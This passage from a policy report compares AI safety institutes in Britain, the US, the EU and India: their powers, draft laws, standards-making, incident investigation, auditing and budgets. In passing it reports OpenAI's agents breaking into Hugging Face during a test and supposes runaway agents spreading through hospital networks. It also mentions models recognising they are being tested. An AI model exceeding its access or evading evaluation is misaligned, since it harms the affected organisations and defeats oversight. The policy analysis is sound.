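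The evidence for this argument is mixed. Pilots' candour with NASA supports it, but that candour depends partly on the regulator's promise to waive penalties. The UK institute had no power to punish companies in 2024, yet most of the leading developers still withheld models from it. Lacking that power helps an institute get candid answers from companies that have decided to cooperate, but it doesn't persuade other companies to do so.

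Regulatory powers would also bring casework, because a regulator has to answer every application, give reasons and defend its decisions in court. If ten developers each submitted one new version a month, the institute would have 120 cases a year. If each case took four specialists five weeks, casework would take 2,400 working weeks a year, more than half of the roughly 4,400 that 100 specialists work. Specialists would have less time to invent new tests, and researchers who joined to study frontier models might leave. The institute's methods would then fall behind the models it judges.

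An institute that tests models and can also block them would have to judge its own tests. If it cleared a model that later helped someone make a weapon, it would have to admit that its test had missed the danger in order to withdraw the model. If it blocked a model and the developer objected that the test was badly designed, the institute would both defend the test and rule on the objection. An appeal to a court would help, but judges would need technical advice, and the best experts might work for the institute or the developer.

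These objections are much stronger against a power to block releases than against a power to compel access. An institute with a legal right to test models makes few formal decisions and does not punish companies for what it finds. Another authority could fine developers that refused access, and could decide on release after hearing from both sides. The institute would lose some of its informal, friendly relations with developers, but the events of 2024 and 2026 suggest that it can't rely on these.

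### Two American bills

Congress has considered two very different roles for the US centre. The House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still within NIST. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers to test for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, assess American and foreign models, and support voluntary standards. The centre would also check whether developers adopt those standards.

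Subsection (i) of the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The centre would measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, which seems to leave room to measure other harms, but it could address them only by persuading others to act.

Subsection (e) also restricts other authorities. Information that a developer gives the director could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the related activity. If a developer told the centre that its model could help design a pathogen, California could not use that disclosure to regulate the developer's work on the model. The state would have to learn of the danger another way, such as through an incident report under its own law, since the bill does not change existing reporting duties.

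It is less clear whether the restriction applies to the centre's own findings. It covers information that companies have "shared with or provided to" the director, while another provision lets the director publish evaluations. A developer could argue that a test result reveals information about a model that the developer supplied in confidence. If Congress wants the centre to be free to publish bad results, it should say so explicitly.

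The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, which left votes in the full House and the Senate still to come.

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the same centre supervise a new auditing industry. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed this discussion draft, dated 2 June. It was a text for comment before formal introduction and had no bill number at that stage.

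Under the draft, the centre would license "independent verification organizations", private auditors that had shown their independence from the AI industry. The auditing would work as follows:

1. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, each large frontier developer would hire a licensed auditor. "Large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies.
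2. The developer would give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If it limited that access in any important way, the auditor would have to record this.
3. The auditor would judge whether the developer was following the law and its own safety framework, and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. The centre would receive the report.
4. Within 30 days, the developer would tell the centre what it planned to do about the findings, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether that was enough.
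5. If new information later made an earlier finding invalid, the auditor would have seven days to tell the centre.

The centre could also order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. The Attorney General and state attorneys general who had joined the scheme could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

These are considerable powers, but the draft does not clearly let anybody block a model. The auditing fines apply to developers that fail to hire an auditor, give it access, file the required report or keep records, and to those that mislead the centre. The report must describe the corrective actions the developer has taken, "if any", so a developer that met these requirements and truthfully reported rejecting every recommendation would apparently owe no fine under those provisions. A separate section does require developers to follow their own published frameworks,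 and a court could order them to comply, which would be the nearest thing to a block. The Commerce Department could also write stricter requirements into regulations.

The arrangement has other weaknesses. Developers would choose their auditors, who would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The centre could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but under the draft, victims of a catastrophe could sue the auditor only over death or serious injury, and only for wilful misconduct. The draft also contains a confidentiality clause much like the one in H.R. 9363. That clause is hard to reconcile with the centre's duty to refer audit findings for enforcement, as a developer's lawyers would surely argue.

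In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, although they could still regulate how people deploy and use them. Some of California's and New York's duties on frontier developers would probably lapse. The auditing rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, whereas the state laws are permanent.

### The British clause of October 2026

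Britain may replace voluntary access to AI companies' systems with compulsory access. According to Smith, the government's 19 October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to test their own models. Ministers could penalise companies that refused.

The clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre relies on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it is based abroad. This is a clever way to cover foreign developers, but it ties the powers to essential services. A companion chatbot that harms lonely teenagers would probably be out of scope unless an essential service used the same model.

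Smith's complaint about the lack of debate is fair, because the government introduced a clause granting this much power at the last substantive stage for amendments.

The GovAI figures that Smith cites on delayed releases are weaker evidence against the clause. Developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain when it had no general law on frontier AI, so a power to inspect models can't have caused those delays. In the EU the figure was 11 per cent. The gap of four percentage points is a better guide to the possible effect of an AI law, though other European laws and the need to support more languages may explain some of it.

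Ministers have considered going further. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Such a restriction would be a true blocking power, held by ministers and limited to emergencies.

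The bill is not yet law and returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is near the top of the ladder. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The AI Office starts by asking a developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or source code. The office can then require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and can ultimately order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before taking any of these measures, the office can open a dialogue with the developer and make its promises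 legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Under the American draft, penalties of $1 million a day for a single violation would take about four years to reach a similar total, although penalties for several violations could run at once.

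In Europe, a developer can put a model on the market without the AI Office's permission, and the office needs a reason to intervene. This is close to the power to block on evidence of danger, and it avoids officially certifying models as safe. But the office may act too late for an open-weight model.

The office both tests and enforces, so if critics of a regulating institute are right, it will have trouble getting candid information and keeping its experts. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether they are. The office has the right to appoint outside experts, which is one way to avoid judging its own tests.

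### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for limits on frontier AI, but they have differed over who should be able to stop a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Anthropic's much milder proposal of July 2025 would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. It would make lying about following the framework illegal, but developers would not need any authority's approval to release a model.

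On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. OpenAI was proposing a common stopping point for the industry, while Anthropic had paused on its own and could decide alone when to resume.

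The companies also disagree about how to measure the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. In a post on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued that developers could easily game this measure. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The draft Great American AI Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of its rules would not apply to those models. A regulator would need the power to change such a threshold quickly, or to define frontier models by what they can do, as H.R. 9363 would have the US centre do.

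An agreement between developers could take effect faster than legislation and cover several countries at once. But a competitor can refuse to join, and a member can leave when it falls behind. A statutory power to block is most useful when a company that had intended to stop decides not to.

### Copyright, fairness, competition and consumer protection

The arguments for letting a public body block a dangerous model do not justify having it enforce every other law that AI companies might break. The EU AI Office is a good test case because the AI Act gives it a role in copyright as well as safety.

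Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt their work out of text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and, for data collected from the web, the most heavily used sites. A newspaper may learn from this that a developer took a great deal from its site, but the summary isn't detailed enough for a novelist to look up a particular book.

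The AI Office checks that the policy and the summary exist and meet the requirements. The recitals to the AI Act, which explain its purpose, exclude a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data and leave copyright enforcement to the existing system. If the novelist thinks a developer has infringed the copyright in a book, they still have to go to court.

Courts can handle such cases without a safety institute. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs, because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, brought the case. An institute could have given useful evidence, since the case depended partly on the kind of extraction test that institutes know how to run. But the court had to decide whether memorised lyrics legally count as a copy, and expertise in frontier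 AI is not enough to decide that.

Combining copyright with safety has caused some difficulty. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Separate chapters let xAI commit to the safety provisions despite this objection, whereas it might have refused to sign a single indivisible code. The European experience therefore supports giving a safety body a small, clearly separate duty to make developers disclose information that other people need to enforce their rights, but it offers little support for having that body decide copyright disputes.

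Competition law is a worse fit, because its aims can conflict with those of safety regulation. A safety regulator might welcome an agreement between OpenAI and its rivals to hold back their most capable models, but competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to delay products. Such an agreement might be justified, but an institute that had spent months persuading developers to sign it should not also decide whether it was legal. The competition authority should decide, and could ask the institute whether the risk was real and whether a less restrictive agreement would reduce it as much.

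Consumer protection is easier to divide between an institute and existing regulators. Suppose PillPal's maker advertises that the app "never misses a dangerous drug combination", and an institute finds that it misses 12 in 200. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can already fine companies up to 10 per cent of their global turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court. The institute would need to supply the test result, but no new AI regulator would be needed. An equality body can also use an institute's measurements of a biased hiring tool, while judging for itself whether the employer had a lawful reason for the difference.

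Supporters of a single AI regulator can reply that this division leaves nobody clearly responsible for general chatbots, and that small authorities may lack the staff to understand a test report. These are real problems, but a single regulator would have to learn medicines, financial and equality law, or hire people from the authorities that already know them. Legislation could fix the gap more easily by naming a lead regulator for general-purpose models. That regulator would take any case no other authority accepted, and the institute would have a duty to send each authority the test results that concern its field.

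## How research, standards and regulatory bodies compare as models

An institute's place in government affects which jobs it can do well. A laboratory inside a standards agency can turn its test methods into standards, which companies already know how to use. One that reports to the minister for AI adoption may find it awkward to publish bad results. Useful points of comparison are who funds each institute, whom it answers to, what it can require of companies, what it must publish, and which functions beyond safety testing would suit it.

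| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | India's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Research institute in the Cabinet Office | Centre in NIST, the measurement agency | Part of the European Commission | Central hub with "cells" in partner organisations |
| Who pays | The government | Congress, through NIST | The EU budget | The IndiaAI Mission, a programme to develop AI |
| Answers to | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary | The Commission | The electronics and IT ministry |
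| Can compel | Nothing yet | Nothing | Documents, access, changes to a model, withdrawal | Nothing |
| Must publish | No test results | No test results | A list of models with systemic risk | No test results |
| Extra functions that fit | Research on AI's effects, advice to regulators | Incident forms, documentation templates | Compulsory incident reports, disclosure of training data | Tests in Indian languages, work on bias, training |

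### Institutes inside a ministry, an agency and an executive

The UK institute sits in the Cabinet Office, which gives it unusual access to power. Its directors wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the next day he asked the institute to publish their letter. But no law sets out what the institute must do, so ministers were able to drop bias from its work with a press release. The Cabinet Office also promotes AI in public services, and the Prime Minister chairs a new cabinet committee that, according to his office, is meant both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage it safely. The institute may therefore have to tell ministers that a model they want departments to buy is unsafe.

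Research on how AI affects people fits the UK institute well, because the institute has already run large experiments and needs no powers to do so. A public complaints service would fit less well, because nothing would oblige a later minister to keep it open.

NIST, the US centre's parent, began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It does not regulate AI, and companies are used to sending engineers to its working groups. The centre is therefore well suited to work that needs agreement more than enforcement, such as designing a common form for incident reports. Its political position is weaker, because the Commerce Secretary, whose department promotes American business, can change its tasks without a vote in Congress, and did so in June 2025. Its budget at the time was $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, according to the Federation of American Scientists'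 *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much larger centre.

The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024, inside its department for digital policy. The office's main duties come from the AI Act, so a new commissioner can't cancel them with a statement. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives outsiders a way to start an inquiry. Of the four bodies, the office is best placed to get incident reports from unwilling companies.

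The EU AI Office is not independent, however. It is part of the European Commission, which also funds and promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A fine on one of them could easily become an issue in tariff talks.

South Korea has given its institute a basis in law without making it a regulator. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run a safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. The minister, not the institute, investigates and fines companies. The Act gives the institute more security than Britain's has, though it says only that the minister "may" run one.

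### India's long consultation

India's public debate covered nearly every function an institute might have. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) made an early case for an Indian institute. They argued that it would bring expertise to the government's AI programme and keep India in the international talks on safety. They also expected companies to support it, because national testing capacity could help prevent burdensome regulation.

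In October 2024 the electronics and IT ministry consulted people outside government on what the institute should focus on, how to organise it and who its partners should be. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, replied with *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). The foundation worried less about hacking or weapons than about AI that makes bad decisions because its training data has gaps. For example, a farming chatbot that learned mostly from English text about large farms might give poor advice to a smallholder who asks in Bhojpuri.

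The foundation wanted the institute to put data quality and ethics first, and to make users aware of what AI systems can't do. It also wanted the institute to look at harms to consumers, such as bias and invasions of privacy, and at harms from making AI, such as heavy use of natural resources and unethical data collection. The institute would help develop ways for people to complain and get redress. Civil society organisations would have at least 20 per cent of the seats in its governing structure.

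The foundation's boldest idea was that every AI project should have a safety committee with an outside member, and that nobody should deploy the system until the committee had cleared it. It modelled these committees on the ones that Indian employers set up to hear complaints of sexual harassment. The institute would only keep a list of suitable outsiders, but requiring the committee's clearance would still be a kind of licensing, though probably a weak one, since one outsider would find it hard to stop a launch that everyone else on the committee wanted.

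In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024), of the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, also argued for more than testing and standards. Sahiba wanted the institute to advise policymakers and companies on risks that arise from how a society uses AI, identify harms specific to India's languages and cultures, and develop safety rules for particular uses in fields such as health and finance.

In December 2024 an opposition MP, Derek O'Brien, asked whether ministers saw the institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology did not answer the question in its reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It confirmed that it had held a consultation on the institute's scope, and described at length the government's plans for computing, skills and start-ups.

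The ministry's reply also listed eight research projects it had chosen to fund, on subjects including machine unlearning, bias, privacy, explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms. None was about weapons or hacking. India was therefore starting with data harms two months before Britain took bias off its institute's list.

### The consensus against regulatory powers

The claim that Indians agreed the institute should not regulate comes from Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025). Ikigai, a law firm that advises technology businesses, invited more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society to a discussion. It reported a consensus against giving the institute regulatory powers like those of the EU AI Office. Participants wanted an advisory body that would support existing regulators and that companies would feel able to talk to.

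This was the consensus at one meeting, and the host's clients had an interest in the outcome. It was not a finding of the government's consultation, and the Digital Empowerment Foundation's clearance committees suggest that opinion elsewhere was more varied. The participants did support several wider functions for the institute: monitoring AI systems after deployment, training policymakers, developers and users, and offering safe environments where small companies could test their products.

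The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025. According to *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published by the ministry's IndiaAI division, the IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute on a hub-and-spoke model, with universities and companies as the spokes. IndiaAI invited partners to apply in May. Each successful partner would open a cell and do the work the institute assigned. The institute's mandate was to develop tools and benchmarks, write guidelines suited to India, run training and awareness programmes, and prepare the country for more advanced AI.

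### What the guidelines assigned to the institute

A committee appointed by the ministry then recommended, in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), that the institute test AI systems and give technical advice while the regulators for each field kept their enforcement powers. Mohanty, who had argued for an institute the year before, was a member of the committee.

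| Function | The institute's part | Who else is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Handling incidents | Help turn reports into risk frameworks for sensitive sectors | Regulators and other authorised bodies run local databases that feed a national one |
| Measuring AI in use | Forecast AI's effects on work, privacy and competition | Regulators monitor harm in their own fields |
| Reducing data harms | Promote tools for testing fairness and reducing bias | The Data Protection Board, for personal data |
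| Informing the public | Run training on AI safety | The government's skills programmes and publicity campaigns |
| Regulating | Explain how existing laws apply to AI | Regulators enforce, and a new AI Governance Group coordinates them |

The committee's plan for reporting incidents resembles NASA's scheme for pilots. Organisations would report confidentially and without penalty, so that the database could show which harms were common and what caused them. Each local database would use the same format, so a bank regulator and a health authority could discover that they had received complaints about the same model.

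### What India's institute has done since

Two years after the consultation, it is hard to tell whether India has an institute. In a foreword to the guidelines, the ministry's top official wrote that the mission had already "instituted" it. But in October 2026 the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, described the institute's formal constitution as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

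The mission has funded research in the meantime. More than 400 teams applied in a second round of funding, and the mission chose five projects, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. In October, Shrivastava put the total at 13, the original eight plus these five, so the mission had apparently added none since. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which has one of the 13 projects, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

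Vatsa's complaint is slightly too harsh if bias counts as a safety issue, because researchers at IIT Bombay published IndiBias, a test of social bias in language models for the Indian context, in 2024. But the institute did not produce that test. India also remains outside the ten-member international network, although the committee wanted the institute to represent the country there.

The government may change the institute's role. In 2025 Ravindran and his colleagues saw no need for a separate AI law. The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument over binding oversight and independent testing, as Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported in September. A month later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He had promised a consultation paper by early November.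 On 6 December it was still delayed, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

India's government has barely tried the network design, so its slow start doesn't prove that the design is bad. A network should suit some functions very well. A university in Chennai is better placed than an office in Delhi to check whether a health chatbot answers as accurately in Tamil as in English, and its researchers may know clinics that would try the chatbot out. Partner universities can also train far more people than a single laboratory could.

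Other functions need a strong hub. A developer with an unreleased model will want to deal with one secure laboratory rather than a dozen campuses. Someone who reports a runaway agent at midnight needs to reach a duty officer. Since companies can host cells, the hub must also ensure that no company tests its own products or a competitor's. A research project usually ends when the team delivers its tool, but monitoring requires someone to keep running that tool on new models.

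### How a standard is made

Several Indian proposals would have the institute write standards, which other organisations already do. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an independent body whose members are the national standards bodies of more than 160 countries. Suppose pharmacists and app makers want a standard test of whether health apps leave out warnings about drug combinations. The process would go roughly like this:

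1. A member proposes the project. The countries on the relevant committee vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a draft. They decide which questions to put to an app, how many times to ask each one, and what counts as a missing warning.
3. The committee comments, and the experts revise the draft until no important objection remains.
4. ISO sends the draft to all its members for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries on the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
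5. ISO publishes the standard, sells copies and reviews it at least every five years.

The voting rule protects minorities. If the only votes come from 30 countries on the committee, a result of 21 to 9 passes the two-thirds test but fails overall, because 30 per cent of the votes are against. The experts would then have to persuade some of the nine opposing countries.

ISO doesn't check whether anyone follows its standards. PillPal's maker could pay a private certifier to test the app, and a national accreditation body would check that the certifier was competent. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

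Because so many people have to agree, a standard usually reflects a wide range of experience, and companies in many countries will accept it. But it also takes about three years to develop. The UK institute found in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in under five months. If that pace held, AI could complete tasks nearly 150 times longer by the time a standard was finished, and a test that was hard when work began would be too easy to be useful.

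Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone those rules. For general-purpose models, the EU AI Office instead brought in independent experts to write a code of practice. They finished it in under ten months, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

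### Where an institute would duplicate standards bodies

An institute would waste its time writing another general guide to managing AI. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing risks. ISO followed that December with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers matters such as who in a company is responsible for AI, how the company assesses risks and what records it keeps. Certifiers already audit companies against the ISO standard.

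Neither document explains how to find out whether a model can break into a defended network. The institutes know something about this because they build the tests and see where the tests go wrong. They can publish a method within weeks and replace it when a new model makes it obsolete. ISO or a national standards body could then write a formal standard for the parts of the method that have stopped changing, such as how to report the number of attempts.

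India's guidelines show how easily the work can overlap. Ravindran and colleagues assigned the drafting of standards and testing frameworks to the institute, but assigned the standardisation of testing procedures to the Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre. These roles are compatible if the institute writes drafts and the standards bodies adopt them. The telecommunication centre has been a partner in three of the first eight research projects, so its engineers should know the methods before they are asked to approve them.

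### The British standards for the G20

Britain now wants its AI Security Institute to help write standards for governments. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The government is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

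China and India belong to the G20, which gives it a clear advantage over the institutes' international network. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that two countries should not settle the rules alone and asked for India and others to take part. A G20 text would give these countries a say, though the group has no laboratory and can't enforce its agreements.

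Drafting such a text would be risky for the institute, because diplomats might need to soften a sentence to win one country's support, and readers might take the result for the institute's scientific opinion. The institute would be safer supplying methods and leaving the political choices to governments. For instance, it could define how testers should report that a model recognised it was being tested, and governments could then decide what the developer must do about it.

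### Investigators who don't regulate

Another kind of body investigates after something has gone wrong. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 within the US Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975. It investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents but can't write rules or fine anyone.

The main reason for independence is that the regulator may be partly to blame. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The board found that Boeing had made unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would react to several alarms at once, and the Federal Aviation Administration had accepted Boeing's safety assessment when it approved the plane. An investigator who worked for the agency would have had to criticise colleagues or a superior.

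Investigators can demand evidence by subpoena, a legally binding order. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It publishes a report and makes recommendations. The transport department must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it, although it may refuse to act. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

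A similar body could have helped after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation was voluntary and, in GovAI's view, too narrow. A board with subpoena powers could have demanded the logs from both companies and asked why OpenAI had not isolated the test. It would need a law requiring developers to keep those logs, since a company can delete them much more easily than an airline can hide a crashed plane. The board could also investigate the UK institute's own accident of July 2026 without a conflict of interest.

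NIST offers a cheaper version. Since 2002 it has been able to send teams to investigate serious building collapses and to issue subpoenas if necessary. It keeps a small permanent staff and brings in outside experts for each case. Its investigation of the World Trade Center led to changes in model building codes, including an extra staircase in very tall buildings. A temporary team of this kind would suit AI if serious incidents turned out to be rare. But NIST does not approve buildings, whereas its AI centre tests models, so someone else would have to lead the investigation of any model the centre had tested.

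The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, has proposed an enlarged US centre that could acquire some of these powers. Its three divisions would test models, respond to emergencies and do safety research. The centre would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would need a highly secure computing facility, because testers who examine a model's internal numbers have to store a copy of them, which foreign spies would want to steal. The White House would study whether the centre also needed an incident reporting system and subpoena powers like those of the transport safety board.

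Subpoenas would help the centre investigate, but the proposal does not give it the board's independence. The centre would stay inside the Commerce Department, and its director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of national security officials. This role makes sense when an agent is spreading through hospital networks and the President needs advice within the hour. But the same director should not lead a later review of whether the centre's tests or the President's response made things worse.

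### Why the United States split its nuclear agency

The United States also learned from having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s critics said the commission was too lenient about radiation limits, reactor design and the location of power stations. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own experts doubted the safety rules the commission was defending.

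Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress did this partly for safety, but also because the government wanted a single agency to develop every source of energy after the 1973 oil crisis, and a nuclear regulator would have fitted badly into it.

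The split did not end the problem at once. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of its staff from its predecessor. Legal independence also does not guarantee independence in practice. President Trump dismissed a member of the transport safety board in May 2025 and a nuclear commissioner the following month.

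India's institute is the closest parallel in AI. The IndiaAI Mission, which is incubating the institute, supplies start-ups with cheap computing. By August 2025 it was also supporting four companies building Indian models, partly by taking shares in the companies. If the institute found a serious fault in one of those models, the Mission would lose money and prestige. The EU AI Office and the British Cabinet Office also promote AI, though their conflict of interest is less direct.

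A body that only tests and advises can do less damage than the Atomic Energy Commission could, because it doesn't license anything. But its parent organization can still influence what it tests and when it publishes. The case for separating the institute from its parent grows with each function that produces bad news about products, and becomes very strong if the institute gains the power to approve or block them.

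### Private auditors and who checks them

Governments can also leave much of the checking to private companies and have the institute set the terms. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the UK institute should do this because it can no longer count on early access to American models. They accept that the institute would need a wider mandate from ministers.

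The institute already publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry's standard tool. A new auditing firm could then start work without building its own software, and two firms that tested PillPal could compare their results more easily. The institute would also help define what an auditor must be able to do before testing AI for power stations or other critical services. UKAS would certify the firms that qualified, and public bodies could hire from the list of certified firms.

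This plan fits a research institute well, since the institute would share methods and expertise without having to judge every product. But a fault in a shared tool could mislead every auditor at once. The plan's supporters also probably overstate how much of an industry the institute has created. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the businesses and think tanks around it with 12,500 jobs, but the government study behind that figure counted 524 firms, only 84 of which specialised in AI assurance.

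Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should concentrate on a few neglected problems, such as how to verify a developer's claims about its work and how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. They warn against stretching its technical staff too thin, and they do not think it should fund outside research or lead the government's own use of AI.

Certifying auditors doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient one, and the draft Great American AI Act has the same weakness. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit, so that developers could no longer choose their own. Companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a new testing agency because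 they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

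The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Auditing an AI system is also harder than measuring pollution from a chimney. Still, the result suggests that an auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them as well as on their qualifications.

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A developer that expected to do badly in an audit could stay out unless the law, its customers or its insurers demanded one. An AI safety institute could help with the other weakness, poor-quality audits, by rechecking some of the auditors' work, as the second set of inspectors did in Gujarat. If auditors examined 40 models a year, the institute could repeat the tests on four of them, chosen at random, and tell the clearinghouse when an auditor had missed something it should have found.

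## What a wider mandate costs in money, staff and independence

Rechecking four audits a year would take about two full-time specialists. Answering an incident line, running experiments on chatbot users and testing for data leaks would take many more. An institute would have to pay them all from a budget that politicians set with model testing in mind.

### What the two institutes have

The US centre has very little money. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. President Biden had asked for $50 million for 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). IFP, a Washington innovation policy think tank, puts the centre's 2026 funding at $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a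 federal technology fund.

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The gap is wider as a share of government spending, and IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year on its centre to match Britain's share.

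Britain's October Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £120 million for the institute, about a quarter of the £500 million. It also lists £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "cyber shield", £40 million for a new unit to deal with rogue AI agents and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These sums come to £479 million, so the £500 million apparently includes biosecurity.

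HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls the £120 million "additional" but gives no period for spending it. If the institute spends it over three years, its budget will rise by £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent. If it spends it all in one year, that year's budget will almost triple.

### The argument over money in Congress

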